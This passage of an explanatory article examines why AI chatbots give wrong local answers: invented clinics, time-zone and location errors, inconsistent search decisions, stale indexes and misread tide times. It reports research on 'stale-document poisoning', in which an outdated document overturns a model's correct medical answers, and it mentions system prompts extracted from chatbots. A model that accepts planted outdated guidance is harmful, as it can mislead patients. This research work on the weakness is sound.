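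In the second version of the restaurant experiment, Chen and colleagues gave each model a list of 100 real restaurants with their addresses and told it to choose ten, and the share of unmatched names fell to 0.0 percent. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that every model did much better when given the Wikipedia page containing the answer. Models can generally select and arrange facts supplied to them, even when they fail to recall those facts on their own.

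*AskNearby* (Niu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a neighbourhood information system built on this principle. When a user asks for a restaurant near an exhibition centre, a language model picks out the place and the kind of business. A map service turns the place into coordinates, and a database finds entries within a set distance, such as one kilometre. The system also searches for related categories and for posts with a similar meaning. Niu and colleagues report that it retrieves information more accurately than the language-model and map systems they compared it with. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the system uses ordinary software to calculate which places are nearby, so it doesn't rely on the language model's training for this.

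The figure of 0.0 percent means only that the models copied names from the list correctly, and some of those restaurants may have closed. If a clinic closed last month and is still on the list, the model will recommend it as fluently as an open one, and the user may trust the answer more because it comes from a "verified" source.

On average, 41.5 percent of the restaurants on the list never appeared in a model's answers to any of the 320 user profiles. All five models omitted the same 18.8 percent, compared with an expected 2.0 percent if their omissions had been independent. The number of Yelp reviews predicted a restaurant's chance of appearing far better than its rating did. The models also recommended more expensive restaurants to tourists than to local residents with the same income.

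For restaurants, this mostly affects the owners' business, but for clinics, a system could keep sending people to a well-known hospital across town and never mention a small clinic round the corner. A developer can reduce this risk by having software sort the clinics by distance, opening hours and the treatment the user needs, and using the model only to explain the result.

### Clinics, shelters and road closures

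Direct measurements of AI answers about health and social services are harder to find than those about restaurants, and the following examples are at least two years old. *Bias and Inaccuracy in AI Chatbot Ophthalmologist Recommendations* tested ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google Bard by asking each for four good eye doctors in each of the 20 most populous U.S. cities, where a model should have had the most information to draw on. Many of the doctors the chatbots named worked in another specialty or in a different place.

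In *Use of large language model-based chatbots in managing the rehabilitation concerns*, researchers asked ChatGPT and Bard questions from stroke survivors and their carers in February 2024. They rated the accuracy of each chatbot's answers as satisfactory in 22 of 30 cases. The main problems arose when the chatbots listed sources of help in Singapore. ChatGPT named a support group that did not exist, the National Stroke Association of Singapore, and Bard invented a financial support scheme. Both chatbots always reminded users to consult a healthcare provider, but this did not warn them that a listed organisation might not exist.

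*Charting a Path to the Quintuple Aim* reports a more favourable example from Philadelphia. ChatGPT suggested local programmes for housing, transport and food that the researchers considered relevant to their patients, although it left out some telephone numbers and links. But even a relevant housing programme may not help a patient if it has stopped taking applications.

It isn't clear whether current models would do better or worse on clinics than on restaurants. Clinics often appear in official registers, which would make them easier to verify, but people write fewer reviews of them, and old pages may still give a doctor's previous address after a move to another practice. The restaurant study and the county questions can't settle this, so a developer who wants to know has to test clinics directly, in small towns as well as cities. An invented clinic can delay treatment, which is more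 serious than a wasted walk to an invented restaurant.

Questions about shelters and road closures depend less on whether a place exists than on its current condition. A list of emergency shelters can stop a model from making up an address, but only the staff know whether there is a free bed tonight. For a road closure, the model usually identifies the right road but has no information about its condition this afternoon.

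## How a system decides to look something up

To report the state of a road this afternoon, an AI system has to look it up, which requires knowing the road and the date. People rarely state these, because they talk as if the listener were in the same place on the same day. The system has to work out the place and time before it can sensibly decide whether to search, and a mistake here affects every later step.

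### Establishing the date and time

The date in a model's system prompt may come from a server on another continent. Many servers use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is seven hours ahead of California in summer. At 5 p.m. on a Friday in California, the date on such a server changes to Saturday, so a climber who asks at 6 p.m. about "tomorrow" could get Sunday's forecast. For tides, an error of a few hours is enough to do harm, because high and low water are about six hours apart on many coasts and a time-zone error of that size would swap them.

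The relevant time is the local time at the place the question is about. Someone in New York who asks whether a clinic in Honolulu is open needs the time in Honolulu. The system therefore has to identify the place before it can determine the time.

### Establishing the place

A phone's satellite receiver can usually determine its position to within several metres in the open, but the chatbot gets that position only if the user allows it. Otherwise, the chatbot can estimate the user's location from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. This usually gives the right country but often the wrong town, because mobile operators may route traffic through a distant city. A VPN, a service that passes a user's traffic through another computer, can make the user appear to be in another country. An account may contain a home address or billing country, but these give the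 wrong location for travellers, who are the most likely to need help with unfamiliar trails and clinics.

Even when a system knows exactly where the user is, the user may be asking about somewhere else. Someone in Roseville who is planning to climb Mount Shasta needs the weather for the mountain, not for Roseville. A system should first look for a place name in the conversation and use the user's location mainly to clarify an ambiguous name, such as whether "Perth" means the city in Australia or the one in Scotland.

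### Questions that leave out the place

In *SITUATED QA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) studied how often the answer to a question depends on when and where someone asks it. They took English questions from four public collections and had people mark those whose answers could change. In some collections, up to 30 percent of the questions had answers that changed over time. Only about 5 percent named a location. The 5 percent figure doesn't show how often people leave the place out, because the makers of such collections tend to reject questions that don't name a place, considering them ambiguous. Zhang and Choi had to create most of their place-dependent questions by deleting place names from existing questions. For example, the answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1959 in the United States and 1 October 1996 in Nigeria.

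Two systems answered these questions, one from stored knowledge and one by looking up passages in Wikipedia. A system that receives no location gives everyone the same answer, so its correct answers show which country it assumed. The lookup system was right for 23.8 percent of the American versions, 10.0 percent of the Indian ones, 5.9 percent of those for other common locations and 2.9 percent of those for rare ones. There were only 42 American and 20 Indian questions, but one would expect this pattern from systems trained mostly on questions from a few countries.

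When the researchers added the place to each question, as in "in Tokyo", the lookup system's accuracy rose from 6.1 to 25.0 percent. For rare locations it rose from 2.9 to 22.1 percent, while the system without lookup went from 4.6 to 9.2 percent. People scored an estimated 34 percent on the same task, which is low because answers had to match the reference exactly. The systems are now five years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. But a current system that receives no location still has to assume one or ask.

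Adding a date helped less. It lowered the lookup system's accuracy from 19.4 to 18.6 percent on time-dependent and other questions combined, and from 44.2 to 28.8 percent on questions whose answers don't change. A developer might therefore want to add the place or date only when the answer depends on it. Zhang and Choi trained a small language model to identify those cases. It was right for 94 percent of questions about time and 81 percent of those about place, close to the 94 and 84 percent people scored on a sample of 50.

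### What a wrong country does to an answer

When a system assumes the wrong country, the mistake is hard to notice because every later step can work correctly. Suppose a storm warning is in force in Perth, Western Australia, and someone there asks about it, but the system assumes they mean Perth in Scotland. It finds the British weather service, reads the page correctly and reports that there is no warning, so the user gets a false all-clear backed by an official source. More searching doesn't help, because other pages about the Scottish city will also show no warning.

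The country also affects how to read search results. A closure notice dated 03/09 means 3 September in Britain and 9 March in the United States, so the same notice could be recent or half a year old. For health questions, the country determines which medicines pharmacies sell without a prescription and which authority has approved them. Zhang and Choi give the example of asking which COVID-19 vaccine "our government" authorised first. The answer is AstraZeneca's in South Korea and Pfizer's in Australia.

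### How precise the location needs to be

Sharing a precise location puts privacy at risk. A few weeks of exact positions can reveal where a person lives and works and which clinic they visit. The chatbot company may keep the positions in its logs, and a lookup may pass them on to a search engine or a weather service. What a user types can also reveal their location. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The chatbots took search terms from earlier parts of a conversation as well as from the latest message, and their queries became more specific about place with each further search. A home town mentioned for one purpose could therefore appear in a query about something else.

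Most local questions don't need an exact position. The country is enough to look up an emergency number, and the region is usually enough to check for a campfire ban. For weather or pharmacies, a system could round the coordinates to two decimal places, which moves a point by less than a kilometre. An exact position matters most for someone who is lost or hurt, and that person should send it directly to the rescue service.

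### What happens when the system asks

A system that asks a short question, such as "Perth in Australia or in Scotland?", doesn't have to guess the place or track the user. But answering questions can change how carefully people read the reply. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recruited 180 people online and gave each of them three everyday decisions, such as arranging a smart lock or a night in New York, each with three firm requirements. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. The researchers had written the replies in advance with the help of language models. Two of the three replies each person saw broke a requirement, for example by proposing a two-week installation when the deadline was one week.

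Participants who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a reply, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 60 percent of the replies unchanged, compared with 46 percent. Some of this difference was reasonable, because the replies followed the preferences they had just given. But they also accepted more of the faulty replies, 52 percent compared with 39 percent. They were especially likely to miss mistakes in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about, accepting 60 percent of the replies with such mistakes and 43 percent of those with mistakes elsewhere.

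The experiment used invented shopping and travel decisions, and the questions were about preferences rather than location. The researchers also planted the same number of mistakes for both groups, whereas asking about the place would normally prevent some. So the result does not justify guessing between two cities called Perth. It does suggest that a user who has just named the right city may check less carefully whether the tide table is for that city. The system can make this check easier by repeating the place and date in the reply, for instance "high water at Fremantle on Saturday 14 November". If one interpretation is much more likely than the others, the system can state it the same way instead of asking. Zheng and colleagues did not test either measure.

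### Written instructions and the model's own judgement

Once the system has a place and a time, the model in most chatbots largely decides whether to search. The surrounding software puts a description of the search tool in the model's input, usually with instructions on when to use it. The model then writes either a reply or a search request. If it writes a request, the software runs the search and adds the results to the input, and the model can answer or search again.

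Models differ widely in how often they search. Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models through their developers' programming interfaces. GPT-5.3-chat ran searches on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. The researchers took the prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and chose them so that half had originally triggered a search. At least 360 of the prompts that had triggered a search in ChatGPT therefore triggered none in GPT-5.3-chat. Different models or settings in ChatGPT could explain this, and the counts don't show how often any of these chatbots searches in everyday use.

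The researchers then tried to separate the effect of the instructions from that of the model. They took the search instructions for three OpenAI models from system prompts that other people had extracted and published. They then tested each model with each set of instructions. The table shows how many of the 1,000 prompts led to a search under each combination.

| Model | GPT-5.3-chat's instructions | GPT-4.1-mini's instructions | o4-mini's instructions |
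|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

Changing the instructions shifted the count by about 30 for two of the models and by 162 for o4-mini, while changing the model under the same instructions shifted it by between 338 and 495. A developer who switches to a newer model without changing the instructions may end up with a system that searches three times as often, or a third as often. However, all three sets of instructions gave general guidance, and an explicit order to search for every question about a closure or a warning might have had a larger effect. A developer can also have ordinary software run the search before the model starts to write, so that the search doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

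In the donated conversations, questions about travel triggered a search more often than questions about health, though the share rose over time for both. This partly makes sense, because the treatment for a sprained ankle changes more slowly than a train timetable. But some health questions depend on facts that change daily, such as whether the local utility has issued a notice to boil tap water or which pharmacy is open tonight. A model that treats these as medical questions may give sound general advice but miss the boil notice.

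### Whether searching improved the answers

When a model chose to search, Amani and colleagues also collected its reply to the same prompt with search switched off. Another model rated the factual accuracy of both replies on a five-point scale. With search, the average rose from 2.81 to 3.50 for GPT-5.3-chat, from 3.30 to 3.81 for Grok-4.3 and from 2.50 to 3.13 for DeepSeek-v4-flash. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched the most, the average fell from 3.41 to 3.29, although the replies became more complete. That fall is too small to mean much, because in a check of 30 samples, the accuracy ratings were within one point of human judges' ratings in only 67 percent of cases.

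Replies scored higher, between 3.85 and 4.42, when the models had not searched. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at recognising when they don't need to search. That may be true, but these prompts could have been easier. The comparison also doesn't include replies to the same prompts with search, so it can't show whether searching would have improved the replies.

### Questions without a word such as "recent"

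Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested this decision on 400 multiple-choice questions for which they knew in advance whether a model should search. Half had widely known answers, so searching was unnecessary. The other half asked about details in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, which they believed were later than the models' training data, so the models needed to search. Every question included the option "not enough information".

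They calculated one score for each half. The Net Awareness Score, for the news questions, is

(A − U) / N

where N is the number of questions, A is the number for which the model searched and answered correctly, and U is the number for which it did not search. A question does not count towards U if the model answered it correctly without searching and gave a sound reason. If the model searched but still failed to answer correctly, the question adds nothing to either number.

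The Knowledge Integrity Score, for the widely known questions, is

(C − W) / M

where M is the number of questions, C is the number that the model answered correctly, with a sound reason and without searching, and W is the number for which it searched or abstained. Both scores run from −1 to 1, and a model that searches only when it needs to scores close to 1 on both. A separate model judged whether the reasons were sound.

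GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.72 and 0.73 on the news questions and 0.79 and 0.76 on the widely known ones. They searched for at least 90 percent of the news questions and 1 percent of the others. Mistral Small scored 0.80 on the widely known questions but −0.51 on the news. Of 191 news questions with a valid result, it searched for and correctly answered 38. For 110, it did not search and either abstained or answered wrongly. In 90 of those 110 cases, it chose "not enough information" although it had a search tool that could have supplied the information. The 38 correct answers and 110 failures alone give a score of (38 − 110) / 191, or −0.38, and correct answers with unsound reasons lower the score further to −0.51.

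The wording of the questions explains part of the good results. Of the 200 news questions, 117 contained a year or a word such as "recent", "current" or "today", compared with one of the widely known questions. On news questions with neither, GPT-5 mini's score fell from 0.83 to 0.58 and Grok 4 Fast's from 0.85 to 0.57. Search rates also fell, from 98 or 99 percent to 82 percent for GPT-5 mini and 77 percent for Grok, and from 34 to 2 percent for Mistral Small.

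This matters for local questions, because people leave such words out. The answer to "Is the Clear Creek trail open?" depends on the day, but only the present tense indicates this. A developer could have the system always search when asked about certain topics, such as closures, opening hours, tides and warnings, however the question is worded. Rewriting the question to include the date might also help, though Pathirage and Srijomkwan did not try it.

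Their exact figures deserve some caution. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and each answered each question only once. Unlike the others, GPT-5 mini was not told to search only for current or obscure facts. The test could not detect whether Gemini 2.5 Flash had searched, and some questions had wrong answer keys or were impossible to answer. *Look It Up* (2025) found a similar gap with different questions, all of which required current information. The models searched for 87.5 to 93.9 percent of them and answered the rest without searching.

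A wrong date can also spoil the search itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer 79 news questions after apparently searching, and in 31 of these cases the reason it gave mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date. Pathirage and Srijomkwan suspect that a fault in their setup kept the search results from reaching the final answer. But a model working from a 2024 date might also reject a genuine page from 2025 because it appears to come from the future, so the model needs the current date both when it decides whether to search and when it reads the results.

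### Chatbots that denied the capture of Maduro

In January 2026 the United States attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied that there had been no invasion and no capture. Perplexity, an AI search service, said that such claims "likely originate from misinformation".

Wired called these replies "expected behavior" because of the models' knowledge cutoffs, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, which wrote the article, disagreed. It put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, two days after the attack, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days,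 so the Tow Center concluded that the fault lay in inconsistent decisions about when to search. It called this a product defect because the companies advertise web search as the way to keep answers current.

The two explanations are compatible, because the cutoff explains why the stored answer was wrong and a missed search would explain why that answer reached the user. The Tow Center's diagnosis is more useful because developers can act on it, but the evidence for it is weak. The Tow Center repeated the question only once, two days later, when there was much more news to find and OpenAI could have changed how it handled the subject. Chatbot companies also use automated routing to decide, before the model answers, how much effort a question gets, and they don't disclose how it works. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and spent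 less computing power on it.

If a user's question presupposes an event that is missing from the system's stored knowledge, that is a good reason to search rather than contradict the user. Contradicting the user could be especially dangerous when the question is about a local hazard. Someone might ask whether the fire near their village has reached the main road, and the system, finding no mention of a fire in its training data, might reply that there isn't one.

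### When a lookup is worth its cost

Always searching would have prevented the denials, but lookups take time, cost money and sometimes make an answer worse. A simple rule can weigh these effects. Let p be the chance that the stored answer is wrong, r the chance that the answer after a lookup is wrong, L the harm that a wrong answer does, and c the cost of the lookup, including the wait. L and c must be in the same unit, such as dollars.

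Answering from stored knowledge costs p × L on average. Looking up first costs r × L + c. The lookup is better if p × L is greater than r × L + c, and subtracting r × L from both sides gives the rule: look up when

(p − r) × L > c

In the earlier example, a clinic's opening hours, learned 300 days ago, had a 76 percent chance of still being correct. If the model had an 80 percent chance of learning them correctly, its stored answer is right with a probability of 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.61, so p is 0.39. If a lookup costs 10 cents and gives the wrong hours one time in ten, and a wasted trip costs the user $30, the left side of the rule is (0.39 − 0.10) × $30, or $8.70, which is far more than 10 cents.

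Ten cents is a high estimate for the cost of a search. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives two totals for the cost of the searches that GPT-5.5 ran in a 500-question test, and the higher one, $5.80, comes to less than 4 cents for each question on which it searched. With a cost of 10 cents and a harm of $30, a lookup is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of an error by more than a third of a percentage point. For questions about safety, the decision will therefore usually depend on whether r is really lower than p, rather than on the cost of a search.

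Search can improve many answers and spoil many others even when the average barely changes. In the same test, Wu and colleagues asked models to describe 500 people and things that had come up in real chats, with and without search. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, described 150 of the 500 accurately without search, and searching made 48 of those descriptions worse. It improved 154 of the other 350. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.85 out of 1 without search and 0.86 when it always searched. Picking the better of the two replies each time would have given 0.94, though some of that gap is due to chance, because picking the better of two variable results always raises the average.

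Sometimes r exceeds p. Suppose a climber asks what to do about worsening altitude sickness. The stored answer is to go down, which has been standard advice for decades, so p might be 0.01. A general web search could turn up a forum post that recommends resting and waiting, so r might be 0.03. If a wrong answer does $50,000 of harm on average, the left side is (0.01 − 0.03) × $50,000, or −$1,000. The system should not run this search even if it is free, and higher stakes strengthen the case against it. But r depends on where the system looks. If it consults only a recognised medical handbook and r falls to 0.002, the left side becomes $400 and the lookup is worthwhile.

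Developers can estimate p and r by running the same questions with search off and on, and they should do this separately for each kind of question. With search, GPT-4.1 gave fewer wrong numbers but more wrong text answers to Gao and colleagues' county questions, so by the rule, search was worth using only for questions with numerical answers.

Estimating r for a single question is harder than estimating p. Wu and colleagues trained small programs to predict, from the internal states of open models, whether each model could answer without help. For most of the models, these predictions were more accurate than the model's own statement about whether it needed help. Programs that predicted whether a search would improve the answer did much worse, because the result also depends on what the search returns and how the model uses it.

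A false all-clear can do much more harm than a needless warning, but the simple rule counts them equally. Suppose that the stored answer about a trail is wrong 10 percent of the time, and that each error is a false all-clear costing $10,000 on average. A lookup is wrong 12 percent of the time, with false all-clears in 2 percent of cases and needless warnings in 10 percent, each of which costs the user a $50 detour. Since r is higher than p, under the simple rule the system would not look it up. But the expected cost is $1,000 for the stored answer and only $205 for the lookup ($200 from false all-clears and $5 from needless warnings), so the system should look it up.

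In an emergency, most of c is the delay. If someone reports chest pain, a system should tell them to call an ambulance without searching first, because that advice is right in any country. If the system already knows roughly where they are, it can give the local number in the same sentence.

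## Why live lookup can still return the wrong conditions

A live lookup can return the wrong conditions if the system searches the wrong source, finds outdated information, or follows the wrong page when several disagree. The resulting reply can still look up to date.

### Search indexes, maps and data feeds

A web search looks only through copies of pages that the search engine saved earlier, not the live pages. Programs called crawlers visit pages and add copies to the engine's index. A crawler may return to a national news site within minutes but not revisit a small ranger district's site for days or weeks. If the rangers close a trail this morning, a search can still return last week's version of their page, which lists the trail as open.

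Some search tools also return only a few sentences from each page, which may not include the date. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tried six search engines for a program that forecasts world events and rejected five because they returned only such extracts, couldn't reliably filter results by date, or cost too much.

The system can avoid the index by opening the page directly. But many websites serve stored, or cached, copies of their pages to save computing time, and the chatbot company may keep its own copies. Even a fresh copy can be out of date if the site's owner has not updated the page.

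A map database holds the positions of places, roads and paths, so it is the right source for where something is. Mother Jones describes a man at a Mount Shasta trailhead whose AI-generated map put prominent features on the wrong side of a nearby mountain. Looking them up in a map database should have prevented that mistake. But an entry for a trail usually records only that the trail exists, not whether snow or fallen trees are on it.

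A data feed supplies values in fixed fields, usually with a unit, a station and a time. Some feeds carry measurements, such as a river's level at a gauge. Others carry forecasts, which the weather service replaces several times a day, or tide predictions, which remain usable for years. Feeds have faults too. A broken gauge may keep repeating its last reading, the nearest weather station may be in the next valley, and tide predictions leave out the effects of wind and air pressure.

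A suitable feed is usually the best place to start when looking up a current condition, because it records what was measured, where and when. For example, Murphy's program instructs the model to call the specialised data source before searching the web for questions about share prices or economic figures. But most trails, clinics and shelters have no feed, so the system has to rely on web pages and work out how old they are.

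### Observation, publication and fetch times

Suppose someone asks on Saturday 7 November 2026 whether they can wade across a creek on a hiking trail. The system finds the ranger district's trail report, which describes the water as ankle-deep. The report has the following history.

| Event | Date | Age on 7 November |
|---|---|---|
| A ranger sees the creek | Thursday 29 October | 9 days |
| The district publishes its weekly report | Monday 2 November | 5 days |
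| A search engine copies the page | Tuesday 3 November | 4 days |
| Heavy rain raises the creek | Thursday 5 November | 2 days |
| The chatbot fetches the copy | Saturday 7 November | 0 days |

The fetch time makes the report look new, but it describes conditions from last week. If creek levels stay about the same for 10 days on average (an assumed figure), the formula for how long facts last gives a 41 percent chance that the description still holds after 9 days. A system that counted from the publication date would get 61 percent, and one that counted from the fetch time would get 100 percent. Even 41 percent is too high here, because the formula doesn't account for the rain.

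The ranger's date may not appear on the page. If the report reads "ankle-deep on Thursday", a reader needs the publication date to tell which Thursday. A model that has only today's date might choose 5 November, the day of the rain.

When a page gives only a publication date, that date sets a minimum age for the observation, because someone must see the creek before reporting on it. The minimum holds only if the date belongs to the current text. Website owners can edit a page without changing its date, as Murphy found when testing the forecasting program on past events. The program was supposed to see only pages from before a certain day, and the search engine filtered out anything with a later date. A second model judged that 341 of the 2,272 results, or 15 percent, still contained later information. No person checked those judgments, and at least one was wrong because the only later date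 was in the title of a link.

The reverse error, treating a page as a report of recent conditions because it mentions a recent date, is more dangerous for someone planning a trip. One of Murphy's search results described average June weather in Dijon, France, and mentioned "June 2025". Gemini 3 Flash classified it as a description of the weather in June 2025 itself. A chatbot that makes the same mistake could present an average as a forecast.

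### Tide times at Sully Island, October 2025

People can walk to Sully Island, off the coast of South Wales, over a rocky causeway around low tide. In October 2025 two people set out to wade back from the island shortly before the tide came in. Tangermann reports in *Two People Almost Drown After Asking ChatGPT When Low Tide Was* that Gordon Hadfield, who owns a restaurant on the shore, shouted at them through a megaphone to turn back. One of the two told the news site WalesOnline that ChatGPT had given the time of low tide as 9:30 a.m. and that the real conditions were completely different.

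That is his own account. Tangermann's article contains no transcript, and it doesn't give the actual tide times or indicate whether ChatGPT searched the web. The danger was real, though. According to Bro Radio's *Sully Island RNLI warning after tidal cut offs*, water can run through the channel at about 8 miles per hour and knock over someone standing in it up to mid-calf. A person who stays on the island may have to wait six hours.

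A general web search is a poor way to find tide times because it can easily return times for the wrong day. On most coasts, including this one, each tide comes about 50 minutes later than the day before. If low tide is at 9:30 a.m. one Saturday, there is a high tide at roughly 9:10 a.m. the next Saturday. A week-old page can therefore list low tide close to the time of today's high tide. An old page would explain the answer the man got, but so would a table for a different port or a time the model made up.

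A tide table avoids these errors because each entry applies to one port and one date. Tidal authorities calculate it by adding many regular cycles, whose size and timing they work out from past measurements at that port. The largest cycle usually repeats every 12 hours and 25 minutes. A chatbot should take the time from a tide table and check its time zone, since some British tables stay on Greenwich Mean Time all year and are an hour behind the clocks in summer.

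People can look up the right tide time and still not know when they can cross. In Bro Radio's *Sully Island visitors caught out by high tide*, two women who had checked the tide times started back just before 5 p.m., three hours before high tide, and found the causeway already under water. According to the British Mountaineering Council's climbing guide *Sully Island*, people can usually cross for 2 to 2.5 hours either side of low tide, and the walk takes about 15 minutes. With high tide at 8 p.m., low tide was at about 1:45 p.m. By the guide's rule, the causeway became impassable between 3:45 and 4:15 p.m., so the women should have set off by 3:30 to be safe.

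The Royal National Lifeboat Institution (RNLI), the charity that runs most of Britain's lifeboats, reports a Bangor University survey in which only 24 percent of the public could read a tide table well enough. A chatbot could help the rest by using the table to tell them the latest time they can leave, if ordinary software does the arithmetic and someone who knows the causeway provides the crossing rule. The RNLI has also posted volunteers at the causeway, who can see the water, and an older RNLI news release describes traffic lights there that showed when it was safe to cross.

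### Where a search goes wrong

When no table or feed exists, the model has to choose between web pages that may contradict each other. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a set of tests called TREK. The study used 144 English questions from three existing collections, chosen because their answers typically change over days or weeks. GPT-5.4 answered 48.6 percent correctly without search and 70.1 percent with it, the best result of the 13 models compared.

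Hu and colleagues then looked for the stage at which each failure occurred. Before retrieval, the model may write a bad query, for example with the wrong year. During retrieval, a good query may still miss the page with the answer because older pages rank above it. After retrieval, the model has the answer in its results but fails to give it because it misreads the right page or other pages distract it.

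To separate these causes, the researchers first checked whether the search had returned the necessary information. They then asked the model the question again with only the right pages. If it still answered incorrectly, it had misread them. If it answered correctly, they put the other pages back, and a wrong answer then showed that those pages had caused the error.

Of the GPT-5.4 failures reviewed, 88.9 percent involved a problem after retrieval and 27.8 percent an earlier one (some had both). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100 and 23.1 percent. The main cause was distraction by conflicting pages. The reported test statistics imply that these percentages come from only 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini, so they could easily change with more questions. The ranking of causes may also differ for small places, because if only one page describes a trail's condition, a search can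 miss it more easily than the result of a football match.

The choice of search tool also mattered. GPT-5.4 scored its 70.1 percent with OpenAI's own search. With three other tools it scored between 36.1 and 43.1 percent, worse than with no search. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, improved with every tool, from 16.7 percent to between 31.9 and 47.2 percent. It had far fewer correct stored answers to lose. A developer who connects a strong model to a cheaper search tool should therefore test whether the tool makes the model's answers worse.

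### Newer pages about somewhere else

In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues gave models a fixed set of pages for each question. They always included the right pages and varied what else was in the set. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Other pages in the set | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 70.1 |
| Outdated pages | 64.6 | 63.9 |
| Outdated pages and pages that answer a different question | 55.6 | 61.8 |
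| Both of these and false pages, with web addresses visible | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| Both of these and false pages, with web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 |

The researchers found pages that answer a different question by changing one condition, such as "worldwide" to "in the United States", and searching for real pages that answered the new version. They preferred pages newer than the right one. For a question about the most Album of the Year wins, a page from 2026 names Taylor Swift, but she holds the record only among artists, and the question wasn't limited to artists. The false pages were either old pages with a new date or copies of the right page with a name changed.

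A model can avoid outdated pages by choosing the newest one. In the two earlier benchmarks the researchers examined, this shortcut was enough because nearly all the wrong pages were older than the right ones. But it fails when the newest page is about something else.

When a search for local conditions returns a page about the wrong thing, the page is often about another place. Suppose the water utility in Milford, Delaware, tells residents on Tuesday to boil their tap water. On Thursday, a Massachusetts newspaper reports that the boil-water notice in Milford, Massachusetts, has ended, but the article just says "Milford". A model that chooses the newest page will tell someone in Delaware that the water is safe.

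The experiment supports this concern, though more strongly for some models than others. Adding pages that answered a different question lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by another 9 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 16.7 points, but lowered Qwen's by only 2. The questions were mostly about subjects such as sport, finance and politics, so nobody yet knows how often a model confuses two towns with the same name.

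The models relied heavily on labels such as dates and website names. When the researchers swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the website names of correct and false pages lowered it by 23.6 points. Trusting a utility's website more than an unknown one is sensible, but a website's name doesn't show whether a notice covers the user's street.

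Requiring GPT-5.4 mini to judge each page's relevance and reliability before answering raised its accuracy from 43.1 to 57.6 percent when false pages were present. When all the pages were real but outdated or off-topic, its accuracy fell from 55.6 to 52.8 percent. A local search mostly returns pages of this second kind, so a general instruction to be careful is unlikely to be enough.

### When outdated guidance replaces a correct answer

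Local answers often include general advice, such as which medicine to take. A model may already have that advice right in its stored knowledge, and a search can then make the answer worse. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) covers 317 cases in which official guidance or rules changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For example, beta-blockers used to be standard after a heart attack for patients whose hearts still pumped normally.

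They asked each model the questions without any document and kept only those it answered correctly. They then asked again with one outdated document in the prompt. Their measure, which they call poisoning, is

W / E

where E is the number of questions the model answered correctly on its own and W is the number of these that it no longer answered correctly after receiving the document. Questions that the model got wrong from the start don't count, so the measure shows only the harm done by the document.

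In the mildest version, the prompt gave the document's year and recommendation without telling the models to follow it. This overturned 30 percent of a small Llama model's correct medical answers and 37 percent of a small Qwen model's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they had learned, the figures rose to 66 and 75 percent. Many developers give their chatbots a similar instruction so that new documents override old stored knowledge. The instruction works well when the documents are current, since the models followed up-to-date documents 97 to 100 percent of the time, but it also makes the chatbot depend entirely on somebody removing the old ones.

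Larger models were not safer. When the models were told to follow the document, it overturned 91 percent of medical answers for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 66 percent for the 8B version. GPT-5.5, a newer model, answered at least 92 percent of the questions correctly on its own. In a separate stress test, one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

These numbers don't measure how often this happens to ordinary users. Each model received only one document, which was always outdated, whereas a real search would often return a current page as well. Software questions were also less vulnerable, at 17 to 35 percent. For a trail or a shelter, the model rarely has a correct stored answer, so it may simply repeat what an outdated page says.

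### Why dates alone did little

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether models can tell when a document has stopped applying. They chose 50 cases in which official sources made clear when the old guidance ended. They gave each model the same old document twice, once with a date when the guidance was still valid and once with a date after it had been replaced. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, and the model chose between the old answer and the new one.

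The score is V − S, where V is the share of old answers while the guidance was valid and S is the share after it had ended. A model that always switches at the right time scores 1, and one whose answers don't depend on the date scores 0. In two further versions, the prompt also included the date the guidance stopped applying, in a sentence in one version and in a small table in the other.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
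|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably infer from ordinary dates whether a document still applies, partly because the dates don't contain that information. A guideline from 2015 may still be in force in 2026. To know that it ended in 2023, the model must have learned about the change in training. With a stated end date, the model only has to compare two dates, which the large models did almost perfectly.

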